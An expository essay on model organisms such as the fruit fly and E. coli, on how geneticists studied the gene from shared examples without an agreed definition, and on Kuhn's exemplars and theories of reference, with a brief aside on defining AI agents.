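# Model organisms as shared examples for biological concepts without agreed definitions

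## What is a model organism, and what does it mean to fix a concept by example?

A model organism is a non-human species that biologists study intensively in the hope that what they learn will also apply to other species, especially humans. The best known are the mouse, the rat, the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*), baker's yeast, the zebrafish, the small weed thale cress, and the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*).

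Biologists studied genes, embryonic development, sleep and disease for decades without agreeing on exactly what those words meant, and still learned a great deal. This seems to be partly because they shared clear examples in model organisms. Two geneticists could disagree about what a gene was while breeding the same kind of fly and counting how many had unusual eye colours.

### Some genetics

Living things carry hereditary information in DNA, a chain molecule made of four kinds of unit. The order of these units is called the sequence. Cells keep their DNA in chromosomes, each of which is one very long DNA molecule with its associated proteins. A human cell normally has 46 chromosomes, a fruit fly cell has eight, and *E. coli* has a single ring-shaped one. All of an organism's DNA is called its genome.

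A gene is roughly a stretch of a chromosome that affects some trait of the organism, usually because the cell uses its sequence as instructions for making a protein. Biologists used the word for decades before they knew that genes consisted of DNA, and they still do not all define it the same way. A mutation is a change in the sequence, and a mutant is an organism that carries one. Many mutations have no visible effect. The first mutations geneticists could use were those that changed something visible, such as eye colour or wing shape, because an unusual trait that passes from parent to offspring is a sign of something inherited.

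Any two known species share a common ancestor. Biologists call a gene or mechanism conserved if both lines of descent have kept it since they split. BRCA1, a gene associated with human breast cancer, has counterparts in the mouse and even in the roundworm. Conservation is the main reason to expect that research on worms will apply to people, but it has to be checked case by case. In *Model Organisms* (2020), the philosophers of science Ankeny and Leonelli describe it as a working assumption in the early years, to be confirmed later, because the detailed sequences needed to check it did not yet exist. Evidence that the amount of DNA in a species has little to do with its complexity counts against another assumption researchers made, that a small genome would be a compact version of a large one.

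### What turns a species into a model organism

Model organisms are a subset of experimental organisms, the species that scientists experiment on. Most are convenient to study because they are small and cheap to keep, breed early and often, and mutate readily or are easy to engineer genetically. Short life cycles are especially useful to geneticists, who have to follow traits through many generations. Anatomists had used the guinea pig since the seventeenth century, and it later served in research on germ theory, vitamin C and the diphtheria vaccine. *What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) recounts how mice and rats displaced it by the middle of the twentieth century, largely because its long pregnancies and low birth rates made it less suitable for genetic work, which was becoming more prominent.

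Researchers then need a standard strain. They cross, select and sometimes genetically alter their animals until they have a stock that varies as little as possible from one generation to the next. Biologists treat this stock as the normal version of the species and call it the "wild type", although it isn't found in the wild. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) traces the rat's success as a laboratory animal partly to 1906, when the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia standardised it. With a standard strain, other laboratories can repeat an experiment on nearly identical animals.

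The rest of what makes a species a model organism is the stock centres, databases and research community around it. Stock centres keep living strains and send them to laboratories. Databases such as FlyBase (for the fruit fly), WormBase and The Arabidopsis Information Resource (for thale cress) hold what researchers have learned about each species, down to single genes. Before the 1990s, researchers shared this information through newsletters, annual meetings and personal contact. Ankeny and Leonelli observe that "worm people" and "weed people" hold meetings organised around their organism, while scientists who work on pigeons go to conferences on behaviour or neurobiology and have no particular tie to other pigeon researchers. Members of a model organism community are expected to contribute strains and data to a common store, and they depend on what others have contributed.

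Sources disagree about how much of this apparatus a species must have to count as a model organism. Ankeny and Leonelli require nearly all of it, so they exclude planarian flatworms and axolotls, which many laboratories use. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a looser definition that includes any organism serving as a model of another, and it places the mouse and the fly further along a scale than the rest.

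### Scope and target

Ankeny and Leonelli describe what an organism is a model *of* in two ways. Representational scope is the range of other organisms to which researchers intend to apply their results. Representational target is the phenomenon or phenomena they use the organism to study. When the anatomist Marcello Malpighi examined frogs' lungs in the seventeenth century because they were simpler than a mammal's and seemed to be built on the same plan, his target was respiration and his scope included mammals.

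Scope and target vary independently. Tammar wallabies have a narrow scope because biologists use them to model reproduction and development in kangaroos and other marsupials, and claim little beyond that. Fruit fly genetics has a far wider scope, since its practitioners routinely apply their results to animals in general. An example of a target is programmed cell death, the orderly process by which an organism disposes of its own cells. Researchers identified key genes that control it in *C. elegans* and later found corresponding genes in humans.

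According to Ankeny and Leonelli, model organisms are distinctive because researchers attribute both a wide scope and a wide target to them. The fly is a model for many species (its scope) and for heredity, development, physiology and evolution (its target). Dogs are good for studying behaviour or disease, but their large genome and slow breeding make them poorly suited to genetics, so their target is narrower. Zebrafish biologists expressed the wide-scope attitude in a slogan, which Ankeny and Leonelli paraphrase as "the fish is a frog . . . is a chicken . . . is a mouse".

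The biologist Jessica Bolker objects to the word "attribute". In her 2022 review of *Model Organisms*, she complained that the book grounds a model's worth in what a scientific community believes about it. She argued that whether a result carries over to another species depends on how well the biology of the two species matches. She seems to be right about the inference from one species to another. A community's belief can explain why thousands of people work on one species of fly, and why they find it natural to generalise from it. But it cannot make the generalisation true, because a whole field can be wrong about how typical a species is.

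### Exemplars and surrogates

Bolker (2009), in *Exemplary and Surrogate Models*, distinguished two roles for model organisms. An organism may be an exemplar of a larger group, as the zebrafish is for vertebrates in developmental biology, or a surrogate for one specific target that researchers cannot easily study directly, as the mouse is for human patients. Biologists tend to confuse the two roles, partly because rodents serve in both.

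Using a species as an exemplar requires different evidence from using it as a surrogate. Someone who uses zebrafish as an exemplar needs zebrafish embryos to develop as vertebrate embryos generally do, and it matters little if one other vertebrate develops differently. Someone who tests a drug on mice as surrogates needs mice to respond to that drug as humans would, whether or not mice are typical mammals. A species can therefore be a good exemplar and a bad surrogate, or the reverse.

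Ankeny and Leonelli reply that the classic model organisms often serve as both, and that the line between basic and applied research, which Bolker's distinction roughly follows, is hard to maintain in practice. They may well be right, but her main point still holds, because a mouse used in both roles has to pass a different test for each.

### How the label spread

Working on a few favoured species is much older than the phrase "model organism". Ankeny and Leonelli searched the scientific literature and found that the term was not in common use even in the late 1980s. It spread with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the whole human DNA sequence. In 1990 two US government departments published a plan for the project's first five years, and it featured five species besides humans: *E. coli*, baker's yeast, the roundworm, the fruit fly and the mouse.

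Sequencing smaller genomes also helped the genome project politically, because it gave the project results to show along the way. The geneticist Shirley Tilghman (1996) compared the project with the superconducting supercollider, a giant American particle accelerator that Congress had cancelled. She reported that many physicists partly blamed the cancellation on the fact that the machine would produce no results until it was switched on. The genome project already had results, including the yeast sequence, which had just come out when Tilghman was writing.

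The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, took up the label next. In February 1999 it held a workshop on non-mammalian species for about 80 scientists. *Non-Mammalian Models Workshop* (Kucherlapati and Valle, 1999) lists five "major" organisms: baker's yeast, the roundworm, the fruit fly, the zebrafish and the frog *Xenopus*. The organisers called these five major because of their place in the tree of life, their experimental history, the number of people working on them, and how much they had contributed to biomedical knowledge. Participants also heard the case for nine more, including the sea urchin, the pufferfish and the chicken. Afterwards NIH set up a committee to coordinate genomic resources for such species, whose remit included databases and stock centres.

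NIH's official list followed in 2000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it had eight entries: mouse, rat, fruit fly, zebrafish, *Xenopus*, roundworm, baker's yeast and a social amoeba. NIH added thale cress the next year, and by 2007 it had also added the chicken, the water flea, a filamentous fungus and a second yeast. The list's web page, *Model Organisms for Biomedical Research*, showed the same thirteen in early 2009.

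*E. coli* was in neither group of organisms at the 1999 workshop, although molecular biologists worked out much of their subject on it. Kucherlapati and Valle credit work on *E. coli* and yeast with revealing how faulty DNA-repair genes contribute to inherited cancers. Human Genome News' *Model Organism Sequence and Function Studies Flourish* (2001) counted the bacterium among the genome project's model organisms, and Ankeny and Leonelli name it as a key example. Part of the reason for the omission is probably that the workshop took its five major organisms from a 1997 panel on cancer research. The omission is hard to read as a considered judgement that *E. coli* is not a model organism.

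According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an internal NIH study made public in 2016 found that projects on model organisms won grants at a higher rate than NIH applications overall. Scientists began to propose their own species as model organisms, and some applied the new term to species that laboratories had used for generations. Others prefer the term "research organisms". The National Institute of General Medical Sciences' *Using Research Organisms* (2022) uses it as the general term and notes that people often say "model organism" when the research concerns human disease.

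Biologists also use the term "model organism" without an agreed definition. They would all accept the mouse and the fruit fly, but they disagree about the flatworm, and an official list leaves out one of the most productive organisms in the history of the subject.

### Definitions and agreed cases

There are two ways to fix what a word applies to. One is to give a definition, which states the necessary and sufficient conditions for the word to apply. A definition of "tree" might be "a tall plant that lives for many years and has a single woody trunk." The other is to show people examples, such as an oak and a pine, and tell them that these are trees and so is anything relevantly like them. Philosophers call this method ostension.

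The definition has the advantage of covering plants nobody has looked at yet. But whoever writes it must already know which features matter, and this one has trouble with hazels, which usually have several stems, and palms, whose trunks contain no true wood. The examples of the oak and the pine don't settle whether hazels and palms are trees, but botanists can investigate them. They can cut down oaks and pines, count the rings, look at the wood under a microscope and work out how water reaches the leaves, and may learn from this which features belong in a good definition. They may also go wrong. For example, a person who had only ever seen oaks could easily conclude that all trees drop their leaves in winter.

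"Exemplar" can also mean a concrete case that a research community agrees falls under a concept and uses to judge further cases, which is close to how the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the word. An example is a particular mutant fly that every geneticist accepts as showing the effect of a gene. Bolker instead uses "exemplar" for a species that represents a group of species. Standard strains work well as exemplars in this second sense because a stock centre can post the sample itself to anyone who is unsure what a colleague means.

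Researchers in artificial intelligence similarly disagree about what makes a system an agent. Companies now offer AI systems that pursue an objective over many steps, choosing their own actions with limited human direction, and people commonly call these agents. Some researchers hold that they must settle the definition before anyone can make such systems safe. If they are right, AI researchers cannot start from agreed cases and leave the definition for later, as the biologists did.

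## How did fruit flies and E. coli let geneticists study the gene before they could say what it was?

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909 and deliberately kept it vague, because biologists had several rival theories of what passes from parent to offspring and he didn't want the word to commit anyone to one of them. He meant only that "something" in the egg or sperm helps to determine a property of the organism that develops from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene* explains that geneticists at the time could identify genes only through differences. If two kinds of fly differ in eye colour and pass the difference on, they must differ in at least one gene. This leaves open what a gene consists of, how big it is and what it does.

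In 1909 Thomas Hunt Morgan, a zoologist at Columbia University, complained about the followers of Gregor Mendel, whose crosses of pea plants had founded genetics. He said they would make up an invisible factor to account for a trait, add a second or a third if one was not enough, and then "explain the facts by the very factors that we invented to account for them". The complaint was fair, because a factor explains very little if the only evidence for it is the trait itself. But his former student Sturtevant (1959) recalls in a memoir, *Thomas Hunt Morgan*, that Morgan quickly dropped these doubts once he knew the experimental results better. Many of those results came from Morgan's own fruit flies.

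### The white-eyed fly

Biologists had been breeding *Drosophila* in laboratories since about 1900. Caltech's *The First Genetic-Linkage Map* (2013) describes how Morgan kept hundreds of strains in quart milk bottles, where the flies grew from egg to adult in about ten days. He had begun working with flies hoping to cause mutations, and he tried heat, salts, acids, radium and X-rays. None seemed to work. X-rays do cause mutations, but he had no good way of detecting them.

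*Sex Limited Inheritance in Drosophila* (Morgan, 1910) reports that a male with white eyes, instead of the normal red, appeared in a fruit fly culture that had been running for nearly a year. Morgan crossed it with its red-eyed sisters and got 1,237 red-eyed offspring and three white-eyed males. He attributed those three to further mutation and ignored them. When he bred the red-eyed offspring with one another, white eyes reappeared, but only in males. He counted 2,459 red-eyed females, 1,011 red-eyed males and 782 white-eyed males.

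The sex chromosomes can explain this. Females have two X chromosomes, while males have an X and a Y. If the gene for eye colour is on the X, the Y has no counterpart, and one normal copy is enough to make the eyes red, the results follow. A son gets his only X from his mother, so the sons of the first cross had red eyes like their mothers. The daughters got a normal X from their mother and a mutant X from their father, so they also had red eyes, but half of their own sons would receive the mutant X and have white eyes. Their daughters would all have red eyes, because each would also receive a normal X from her red-eyed father.

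Unlike the inventions Morgan had complained about, this explanation made predictions about crosses he had not used to construct it. For example, if a white-eyed female mates with a red-eyed male, all the daughters should have red eyes and all the sons white. To get white-eyed females, Morgan crossed the original male with some of its daughters, which should give four groups of equal size. He got 129 red-eyed females, 132 red-eyed males, 88 white-eyed females and 86 white-eyed males. (The white-eyed groups were small in both experiments, probably because white-eyed flies survive less well.) When he mated white-eyed females with red-eyed males, all the offspring had the predicted eye colors.

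The fly also helped with the puzzle of which sex has the mismatched pair of sex chromosomes. Microscopy showed that males had it in several groups of insects, but breeding experiments on moths, canaries and chickens indicated that females had it in those animals. In *Drosophila*, both kinds of evidence were available for one species, and both indicated that the male had the mismatched pair. By early 1911 Morgan had noticed that human pedigrees of colour-blindness showed the same pattern of inheritance as white eyes in his flies.

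Calvin Bridges, another of Morgan's students, got the best evidence for the chromosome explanation from exceptions to the rule. Rarely, a white-eyed mother and a red-eyed father had a white-eyed daughter. Bridges argued that such a daughter must have received both her X chromosomes from her mother, and a Y instead of an X from her father. He looked at the cells of these females under the microscope and found two Xs and a Y.

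### Sturtevant's map

Morgan's group soon found several more mutations that were inherited in the same pattern as white eyes, so they were presumably all on the X chromosome. Traits whose genes share a chromosome tend to be inherited together, which geneticists call linkage. Linked traits sometimes separate because paired chromosomes can swap stretches when a female makes her eggs, a process called crossing over. In 1911 Morgan suggested that crossing over separates two genes more often the further apart they lie.

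Alfred Sturtevant, then an undergraduate in the laboratory, realised that he could use the frequency of crossing over to measure the distance between genes. By his own account, he took the laboratory's data home and worked out the order of the genes that night. He published a finished version in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila* (Sturtevant, 1913).

ROTEL's *Calculating map distances with a dihybrid testcross* works through one of his crosses, which involved white eyes and miniature wings. He began with females that had both mutations and males that had neither. Each daughter therefore had one X with both mutations and one X with neither. He mated these daughters with white-eyed, miniature-winged males, whose X could not hide a mutation from the mother. Without crossing over, every fly in the next generation would have had both mutations or neither. Of the 1,249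 flies, 382 had both and 395 had neither, but 225 had only white eyes and 247 had only miniature wings. The last two groups are the crossovers, which total 472 flies, or 38 percent. When Sturtevant pooled this cross with others, he had 1,643 crossovers among 4,749 flies, or 34.6 percent. He treated one percent of crossovers as one unit of distance.

To put genes in order, he needed the percentages for several pairs. Yellow body and white eyes separated in 1.0 percent of flies, white eyes and vermilion (bright red) eyes in 29.7 percent, and yellow body and vermilion eyes in 32.2 percent. Yellow and vermilion separated most often, so they go at the ends, with white between them. If the genes lie on a line, the two shorter distances should add up to the longest, and they nearly do (30.7 against 32.2). Miniature wings separated from vermilion eyes in only 3.0 percent of flies, but they separated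 from white eyes slightly more often than vermilion did, so miniature goes just beyond vermilion. Rudimentary wings separated from vermilion in 26.9 percent and from white in 45.2 percent, so rudimentary goes at the far end.

For each pair of genes, the table compares the sum of the short distances between them along the map with the distance Sturtevant found by counting crossovers between the two directly.

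| Pair of genes | Sum of short steps | Direct count (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| yellow and vermilion | 30.7 | 32.2 |
| white and miniature | 32.7 | 33.7 |
| yellow and miniature | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| white and rudimentary | 56.6 | 45.2 |
| yellow and rudimentary | 57.6 | 37.6 |

The first three rows agree quite well and the last two do not, mainly because of double crossing over. Suppose that one X carries the yellow and rudimentary mutations near its two ends and its partner carries neither. A single exchange between the two genes separates the mutations. A second exchange brings them back together, so the resulting fly looks as if no exchange had happened, and neither one is counted. The further apart two genes are, the more exchanges go uncounted, and for very distant genes the percentage levels off at around 50, the same as for unlinked genes. Small samples and weak flies probably also distorted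 the figures for rudimentary wings, since yellow separated from rudimentary less often than white did, even though yellow lies further away. Sturtevant therefore relied on short distances and added them up.

He also saw signs that one crossover makes another nearby less likely. According to *Genetic Interference*, crossing over between yellow and white occurred in 1 of 69 eggs or sperm when there was no crossover between white and miniature, and in 1 of 441 when there was. Those numbers were too small to rule out chance, but later experiments confirmed the effect.

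Sturtevant could not know whether his distances were physical distances, because chromosomes might exchange pieces more readily in some places than in others. By the 1930s geneticists could match positions on the map to landmarks visible on the chromosomes under a microscope. The genes were in the order the map showed, but their spacing was often different.

Two of Sturtevant's six factors, those for white eyes and for eosin (pinkish) eyes, had never separated in any cross, and he gave them a single place on the map. Geneticists soon decided that the two were versions of one gene, although they didn't know what a gene was. Their working rule was roughly that mutations belong to the same gene if they affect the same trait and crossing over never separates them.

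### Real or fictitious?

Morgan won the 1933 Nobel Prize for his discoveries about the role of chromosomes in heredity. In his Nobel lecture, *The Relation of Genetics to Physiology and Medicine*, Morgan (1934) said that geneticists had no consensus on what genes were, or even on whether they were real or purely fictitious. He added that this made no difference to their experiments. Whether a gene was a material particle or a hypothetical unit, they could use breeding to assign it to a chromosome and find its place there.

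He was right about mapping. A genetic map needs only counts of flies, so a geneticist who thinks genes are particles and one who thinks they are a convenient fiction will both get 34.6 percent from the same 4,749 flies. The disagreement was serious. The geneticist Richard Goldschmidt doubted that genes were separate units at all, partly because some had different effects when they moved to another part of a chromosome. He wanted to treat the chromosome as a whole, but he and his opponents could still argue about the same flies.

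It did make a difference to other questions. Hermann Muller, who had worked in Morgan's group, wanted to know how a gene copies itself, and why it copies its own mutations just as faithfully. In the late 1920s he showed that X-rays cause mutations in flies. This is a good reason to think that genes are physical objects, because radiation can only damage something physical. But crossing flies could not reveal what genes were made of. To find out, geneticists needed an organism with simpler chemistry that they could grow in much larger numbers.

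### How E. coli became the standard bacterium

*E. coli* was convenient to study because it lives on a simple mixture of sugar and salts, most laboratory strains are harmless, and it can divide about every 20 minutes in a rich broth. Many other bacteria would also have been convenient, and chance played a large part in the choice of *E. coli*.

One line of work began in Morgan's department at the California Institute of Technology, where he had moved by 1937. The German physicist Max Delbrück came there to study fruit flies, but he found the fly literature difficult and joined Emory Ellis, who was already growing phages (viruses that infect bacteria) on *E. coli*. Phages appealed to Delbrück and others because they suspected that a virus was little more than a "naked gene". As more people took up phages, each with a favourite virus and a favourite bacterium, their results became hard to compare.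 In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, and to grow them on a single strain of *E. coli* called B. Sharing these viruses helped them much more than agreeing on what a virus was would have.

In 1922, bacteriologists at Stanford University isolated the other main strain, K-12, from a patient recovering from diphtheria, and kept it for routine use. Edward Tatum used it for his work on mutants because it was at hand. In 1946, he and Joshua Lederberg tested whether bacteria could exchange genes by mixing two K-12 mutants that each needed different nutrients and looking for offspring that needed none of them. They found a few. They were very lucky, because K-12 carries a piece of DNA that lets it pass genes to other bacteria, and most strains of *E. coli* would have produced no such offspring. After that, geneticists who wanted to cross bacteria had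 a strong reason to use K-12, and each new mutant made the strain more useful to others.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early phage work was as formal as fly genetics. Researchers could show that viruses mutate and exchange genes, but not what the genes were. Chemical experiments in the 1940s and early 1950s provided evidence that genes consist of DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick worked out DNA's structure in 1953. It then made sense to ask how a genetic map corresponds to a chain of chemical units. Seymour Benzer, an American physicist turned biologist, tried to find out by mapping one small region of a phage's genome as finely as he could.

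### Benzer's rII experiments

Fly geneticists already had reason to think that their working rule was too simple. In 1952 Edward Lewis found that white and apricot, two eye-colour mutations that geneticists had considered versions of one gene, occasionally separate, but so rarely that he had to examine tens of thousands of flies. By contrast, an experimenter with phages can examine millions of viruses in an afternoon.

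Benzer used the phage T4. When T4 infects a layer of E. coli on a dish, each virus and its descendants kill the cells around it and leave a clear spot called a plaque. Mutants called rII leave unusually large plaques on strain B, but Benzer noticed that they leave none on K-12 bacteria that carry a dormant virus called lambda. Normal T4 grows on both, so he could grow his mutants on strain B and use the K-12 strain to detect the occasional normal virus among a very large number of mutants.

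He used a complementation test to find out whether two mutants had lost the same function. Neither mutant could grow alone in the K-12 bacteria, so he infected them with both at once. If the mutants are defective in different functions, each can supply what the other lacks, and the cell bursts and releases new viruses. If both lack the same function, very little happens. The rII mutants fell into two groups, A and B. Any A mutant could grow with any B mutant, but two mutants from the same group could not grow together.

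Benzer needed a control, because a mutation might cause harm that a normal copy could not correct. He compared these infections with others in which one virus carried both mutations and the other was normal, and found that those bacteria always produced viruses. Geneticists call the arrangement with both mutations on one DNA molecule *cis* and the arrangement with one on each *trans*, so Benzer called each unit of function, such as A or B, a "cistron".

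Benzer used the recombination test to find out whether two mutations were in the same place. He infected strain B, where both mutants grow, with the two together so that their DNA could cross over. If the mutations lie at different points, an exchange between them produces one virus with neither mutation and another with both. He then put some of the offspring on strain B, to count all of them, and some on the K-12 strain, to count only the normal ones. If a sample contained ten million viruses and ten thousand grew on K-12, he would expect about as many double mutants, which he could not count separately. He would therefore double the ten thousand and get a recombination frequency of 0.2 percent. Sturtevant had measured the same quantity with white eyes and miniature wings.

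Two mutants from the same group had lost the same function, and so counted as defective in one gene, but they could often recombine to produce a normal virus. Crossing over therefore takes place inside genes as well as between them. Most geneticists had pictured genes as like beads on a string, with exchanges breaking only the string.

Benzer had hundreds of rII mutants, too many to test every pair, so he first crossed each new one with mutants that had lost a whole stretch of DNA. If a cross produced no normal viruses, the new mutation had to lie within the missing stretch. A few such crosses narrowed down its position, and he then had to compare it only with other mutations in the same small segment. By 1961 he had sorted more than two thousand mutations into about 300 sites, all in a single line. The mutations were spread very unevenly, with several hundred at one site.

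The bead picture had assumed that a gene did one job, mutated as a whole, and could not be split by crossing over. Benzer found that the units of function, mutation and recombination have very different sizes. In 1957 he estimated that the smallest piece recombination could separate, which he called a "recon", was no more than about two chemical units along the DNA. The smallest piece that could mutate, the "muton", might be as short as five or so. The functional unit, the "cistron", was hundreds of units long or more. "Recon" and "muton" didn't last, because both pieces turned out to be single chemical units of DNA, which already had a name. "Cistron" survived for longer, but most biologists went back to saying "gene" and usually meant the functional unit.

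Benzer could do all this without first deciding which of the three was the gene. He needed a large collection of mutants that everyone accepted as mutants, two strains of bacteria, and tests that gave the same results in other laboratories.

### A gene that switches off others

Morgan had suspected that genes do not all work all the time. UNSW Embryology's *Embryology History* quotes him suggesting in his Nobel lecture that "different batteries of genes" might come into action one after another as an embryo develops. But he had no example he could study piece by piece. Biologists later found one in how *E. coli* digests lactose, the sugar in milk.

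*E. coli* makes very little of the enzyme that breaks down lactose until the sugar is present, and then makes up to about a thousand times as much. François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, studied mutants that made the enzyme all the time because they had lost this control. In an experiment published in 1959, they and Arthur Pardee transferred working copies of the enzyme gene and the control gene from one strain of bacteria to another in which both were defective. The recipients started to make the enzyme within minutes, although no lactose was present. An hour or two later they stopped, unless the experimenters added a substance that acts like lactose. The control gene therefore seemed to produce something that builds up in the cell and stops it from making the enzyme. Jacob and Monod called this the repressor.

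Jacob and Monod also found mutants with a different fault. To tell the two kinds apart, they used bacteria with a second copy of the lactose genes, much as Benzer had put two viruses in one cell. If the fault was in the repressor gene, one good copy anywhere in the cell restored control, because the repressor can move from one DNA molecule to another. In the new mutants, a good copy on another DNA molecule did not help, and only the genes on the same molecule as the mutation stayed switched on. They concluded that the mutation had damaged the place on the DNA where the repressor acts, which they called the operator.

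In 1961 Jacob and Monod described a row of neighbouring genes in E. coli with a site called the operator at its start, and they called the whole arrangement an operon. A repressor attaches to the operator and stops the cell from using the genes. When lactose enters the cell, a sugar made from it binds to the repressor, which comes off the DNA, and the cell starts to make the enzymes that the genes encode. This lac operon became the case that biologists learned first and compared others with, before anyone knew what the repressor was. Jacob and Monod had guessed that it was RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, but in 1966 Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it and found that it was a protein.

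The operator makes it hard to define a gene. Biologists had been using the rule of thumb that each gene is responsible for one enzyme, based on Tatum's earlier work with George Beadle on bread mould. The operator makes no enzyme or other protein, but it has a place on the genetic map and its mutations are inherited, so it fits Johannsen's "something". Most biologists now say that it isn't a gene, but geneticists could find out how it worked without settling that question.

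The lac operon was such a good example that it also misled many geneticists. In the 1960s Ellis Englesberg studied how *E. coli* uses another sugar, arabinose, and found a protein that switches genes on. Many of his colleagues were slow to believe him because they expected regulation to work by switching genes off, as it did in the lac operon. The lac operon later turned out to need an activating protein too.

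### From bacteria to elephants

Monod famously said in 1954 that anything found to be true of *E. coli* must also be true of elephants. The Dutch microbiologist Albert Jan Kluyver had said of metabolism in 1926 that from the elephant to the butyric acid bacterium "it is all the same". He and his associate Hendrick Donker argued that the chemical reactions that keep different organisms alive are variations on a few basic types, so biochemists could learn about all of them from microbes.

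Monod's version was bolder because he named one species and said "must". In 1954 this can only have been a prediction, since the structure of DNA had been known for just a year, the operon was still to come, and nobody had deciphered any of the genetic code, the system by which cells translate DNA into protein. Mendel had been much more careful about his peas, leaving it to further experiments to show whether other plants followed the same rules. Monod's prediction held up very well for the genetic code, which is almost the same in *E. coli* and elephants, but less well for how genes are laid out and controlled. Biologists later learned, for example, that most animal genes come in separated pieces.

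### Did the fly and the bacterium replace a definition?

Johannsen's word "gene" had almost no content, and the leading geneticists could not agree whether it referred to anything real. On one reading, they could still study the gene because they shared a set of cases, such as the white-eyed fly and later the rII mutants and the lac operon, along with the stocks that let anybody check them. They extended the word to whatever behaved like these cases. Philosophers have theories of how a word can keep referring to the same thing while its users change their minds about what it is, and the gene is a natural example.

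On the other reading, geneticists had practical definitions all along. Sturtevant put the white and eosin mutations at the same location because crossing over never separated them. Benzer put two mutations in the same cistron if they failed his complementation test. If geneticists in different laboratories can agree on whether two mutations are in the same gene, they arguably know well enough what "gene" means. On this view, the lack of consensus Morgan described was about what genes are made of, which a definition need not include, just as people could tell gold from brass before they knew about atoms.

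The second reading seems right about daily practice. Without a rule for telling one gene from two, Morgan could not have mapped the genes of his odd-looking flies. But the rules do not amount to a definition in the strict sense of necessary and sufficient conditions, and they sometimes conflict. With enough flies, the rule about crossing over splits white into several genes, while the complementation test generally leaves it as one. Some geneticists responded to Lewis's result by treating white and apricot as close neighbours instead of versions of one gene. The complementation test also has exceptions, because two damaged copies of a single gene can sometimes make up for each other when the proteins they produce join together and partly work.

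When a rule for telling genes apart gave a strange answer, geneticists changed the rule and kept breeding from the white-eyed fly and the rII mutants. That is hard to explain if the rule gave the word "gene" its meaning. The rules also depended on the organisms. A complementation test requires a way to get two versions of a gene into one cell, and mapping a gene finely requires a great many offspring. Flies and phages provided both. So the shared organisms probably did replace a definition of what a gene is, but geneticists still needed explicit tests to tell one gene from two.

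## Why can an agreed example do some of the work of a definition?

Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, describes how the historian of science Thomas Kuhn got stuck on a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), his book on how sciences change. He wanted to explain why scientists in a settled field agree so readily about which problems to work on and what counts as solving them. He assumed at first that they must share definitions and axioms, but he knew enough history to see that they didn't. He decided that they shared examples of successful work instead, and called these paradigms. But he used the word in many ways in the book (one commentator found at least twenty-two), so in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* he gave the shared examples their own name, "exemplars".

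### Learning from samples

Physics students often told Kuhn that they had read a chapter, understood it perfectly, and then couldn't do the problems at the end. They knew Newton's law, *f = ma* (force equals mass times acceleration), but a physicist has to rewrite the law for each kind of problem. For a falling body it becomes *mg = m d²s/dt²*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *s* is the distance fallen. For a pendulum of length *l* at an angle θ it becomes *mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²*. Textbooks contain very few rules for choosing the right version. Students usually get past this difficulty by seeing that the new problem is like one they have already solved.

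Kuhn found the same pattern in the history of physics. Galileo showed that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb another slope to its original height, and he came to see a pendulum as a similar case. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as many tiny pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli treated water leaving a tank much like Huygens's pendulum, and worked out how fast it flows without using Newton's laws.

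Kuhn's simplest case is a small boy at the zoo who can recognise birds but can't tell swans, geese and ducks apart. His father points to a bird and tells him it is a swan. The boy soon calls another bird a swan, and his father tells him it is a goose. After a few more corrections the boy can identify all three as well as his father can, although he may be unable to define a swan. He has also learned that these birds come in separate groups with nothing in between.

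Kuhn asks whether a definition would serve the boy better. If each bird is a point on a sheet of paper, with similar birds close together, then swans, geese and ducks form three clusters, and a definition of "swan" is a line around one of them. If the boy draws the line tightly, the next slightly unusual swan may fall outside it. If he draws the lines so far out that they fill the page, he has a name for every possible bird, but he has lost the information that there are no birds between swans and geese. A compromise works for a while, but he may have to move the line whenever he meets another swan.

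A more worrying problem is that two definitions can give the same result in every past case and different results in the next one. According to Ohm's law, the current through a wire equals the voltage divided by the resistance. Someone could define resistance as voltage divided by current, or as what physicists measure with a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit that compares an unknown resistance with known ones. Suppose a physicist applies a much higher voltage than anyone has before, and the ratio of voltage to current changes. Ohm's law then fails at high voltages under the bridge definition, but under the ratio definition it cannot fail, so the resistance must have changed. Anyone who chose between these definitions beforehand would have decided, without evidence, whether the law had failed or the resistance had changed.

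This seems to be Kuhn's best argument for putting off a definition. But he concedes that the boy would have needed a definition to tell swans from geese if he had met a series of birds that bridged the gap between them. Learning from samples works well when the cases fall into clusters, and whether they do depends on the subject, not on the quality of the teaching.

### Names tied to objects

Kuhn's account explains how people come to agree about new cases, but not how a whole community can be wrong about what something is and still be talking about it, as some early geneticists were about genes. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam worked on this problem in the 1970s and rejected the view that a word refers to whatever fits the description in the speaker's mind.

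Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, gives counterexamples to that view. He can talk about weasels, although he couldn't tell one from a stoat. Someone who thought tigers were spotted, plant-eating dogs could still be talking about tigers, but would have false beliefs about them. Both rely on other people who know the animals better. Those experts may not have a description either, because they can apply a word to some samples and to anything sufficiently similar. Chemists first fixed what "acid" referred to by labelling particular substances, and could only later pick out acids by description, as compounds that can supply hydrogen ions.

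Type specimens in taxonomy, the classification of living things, are the simplest case of a name tied to an object. A zoologist who names a new species normally designates one preserved animal as its type specimen, and the name then goes with whichever species that animal belongs to. The name survives even if her description turns out to be wrong. If she mixed up two species, the one that includes the type specimen keeps the name. The specimen does not have to be typical, and may be young or damaged.

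A genus, a group of related species, has a type species in the same way. The type species of *Drosophila* is *Drosophila funebris*, which is not closely related to the laboratory fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. Some taxonomists want to split this very large genus. If they put the two species in different genera, *funebris* would keep the name *Drosophila*, and the laboratory fly would probably become *Sophophora melanogaster*. In 2010 the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature refused a request to make *melanogaster* the type species.

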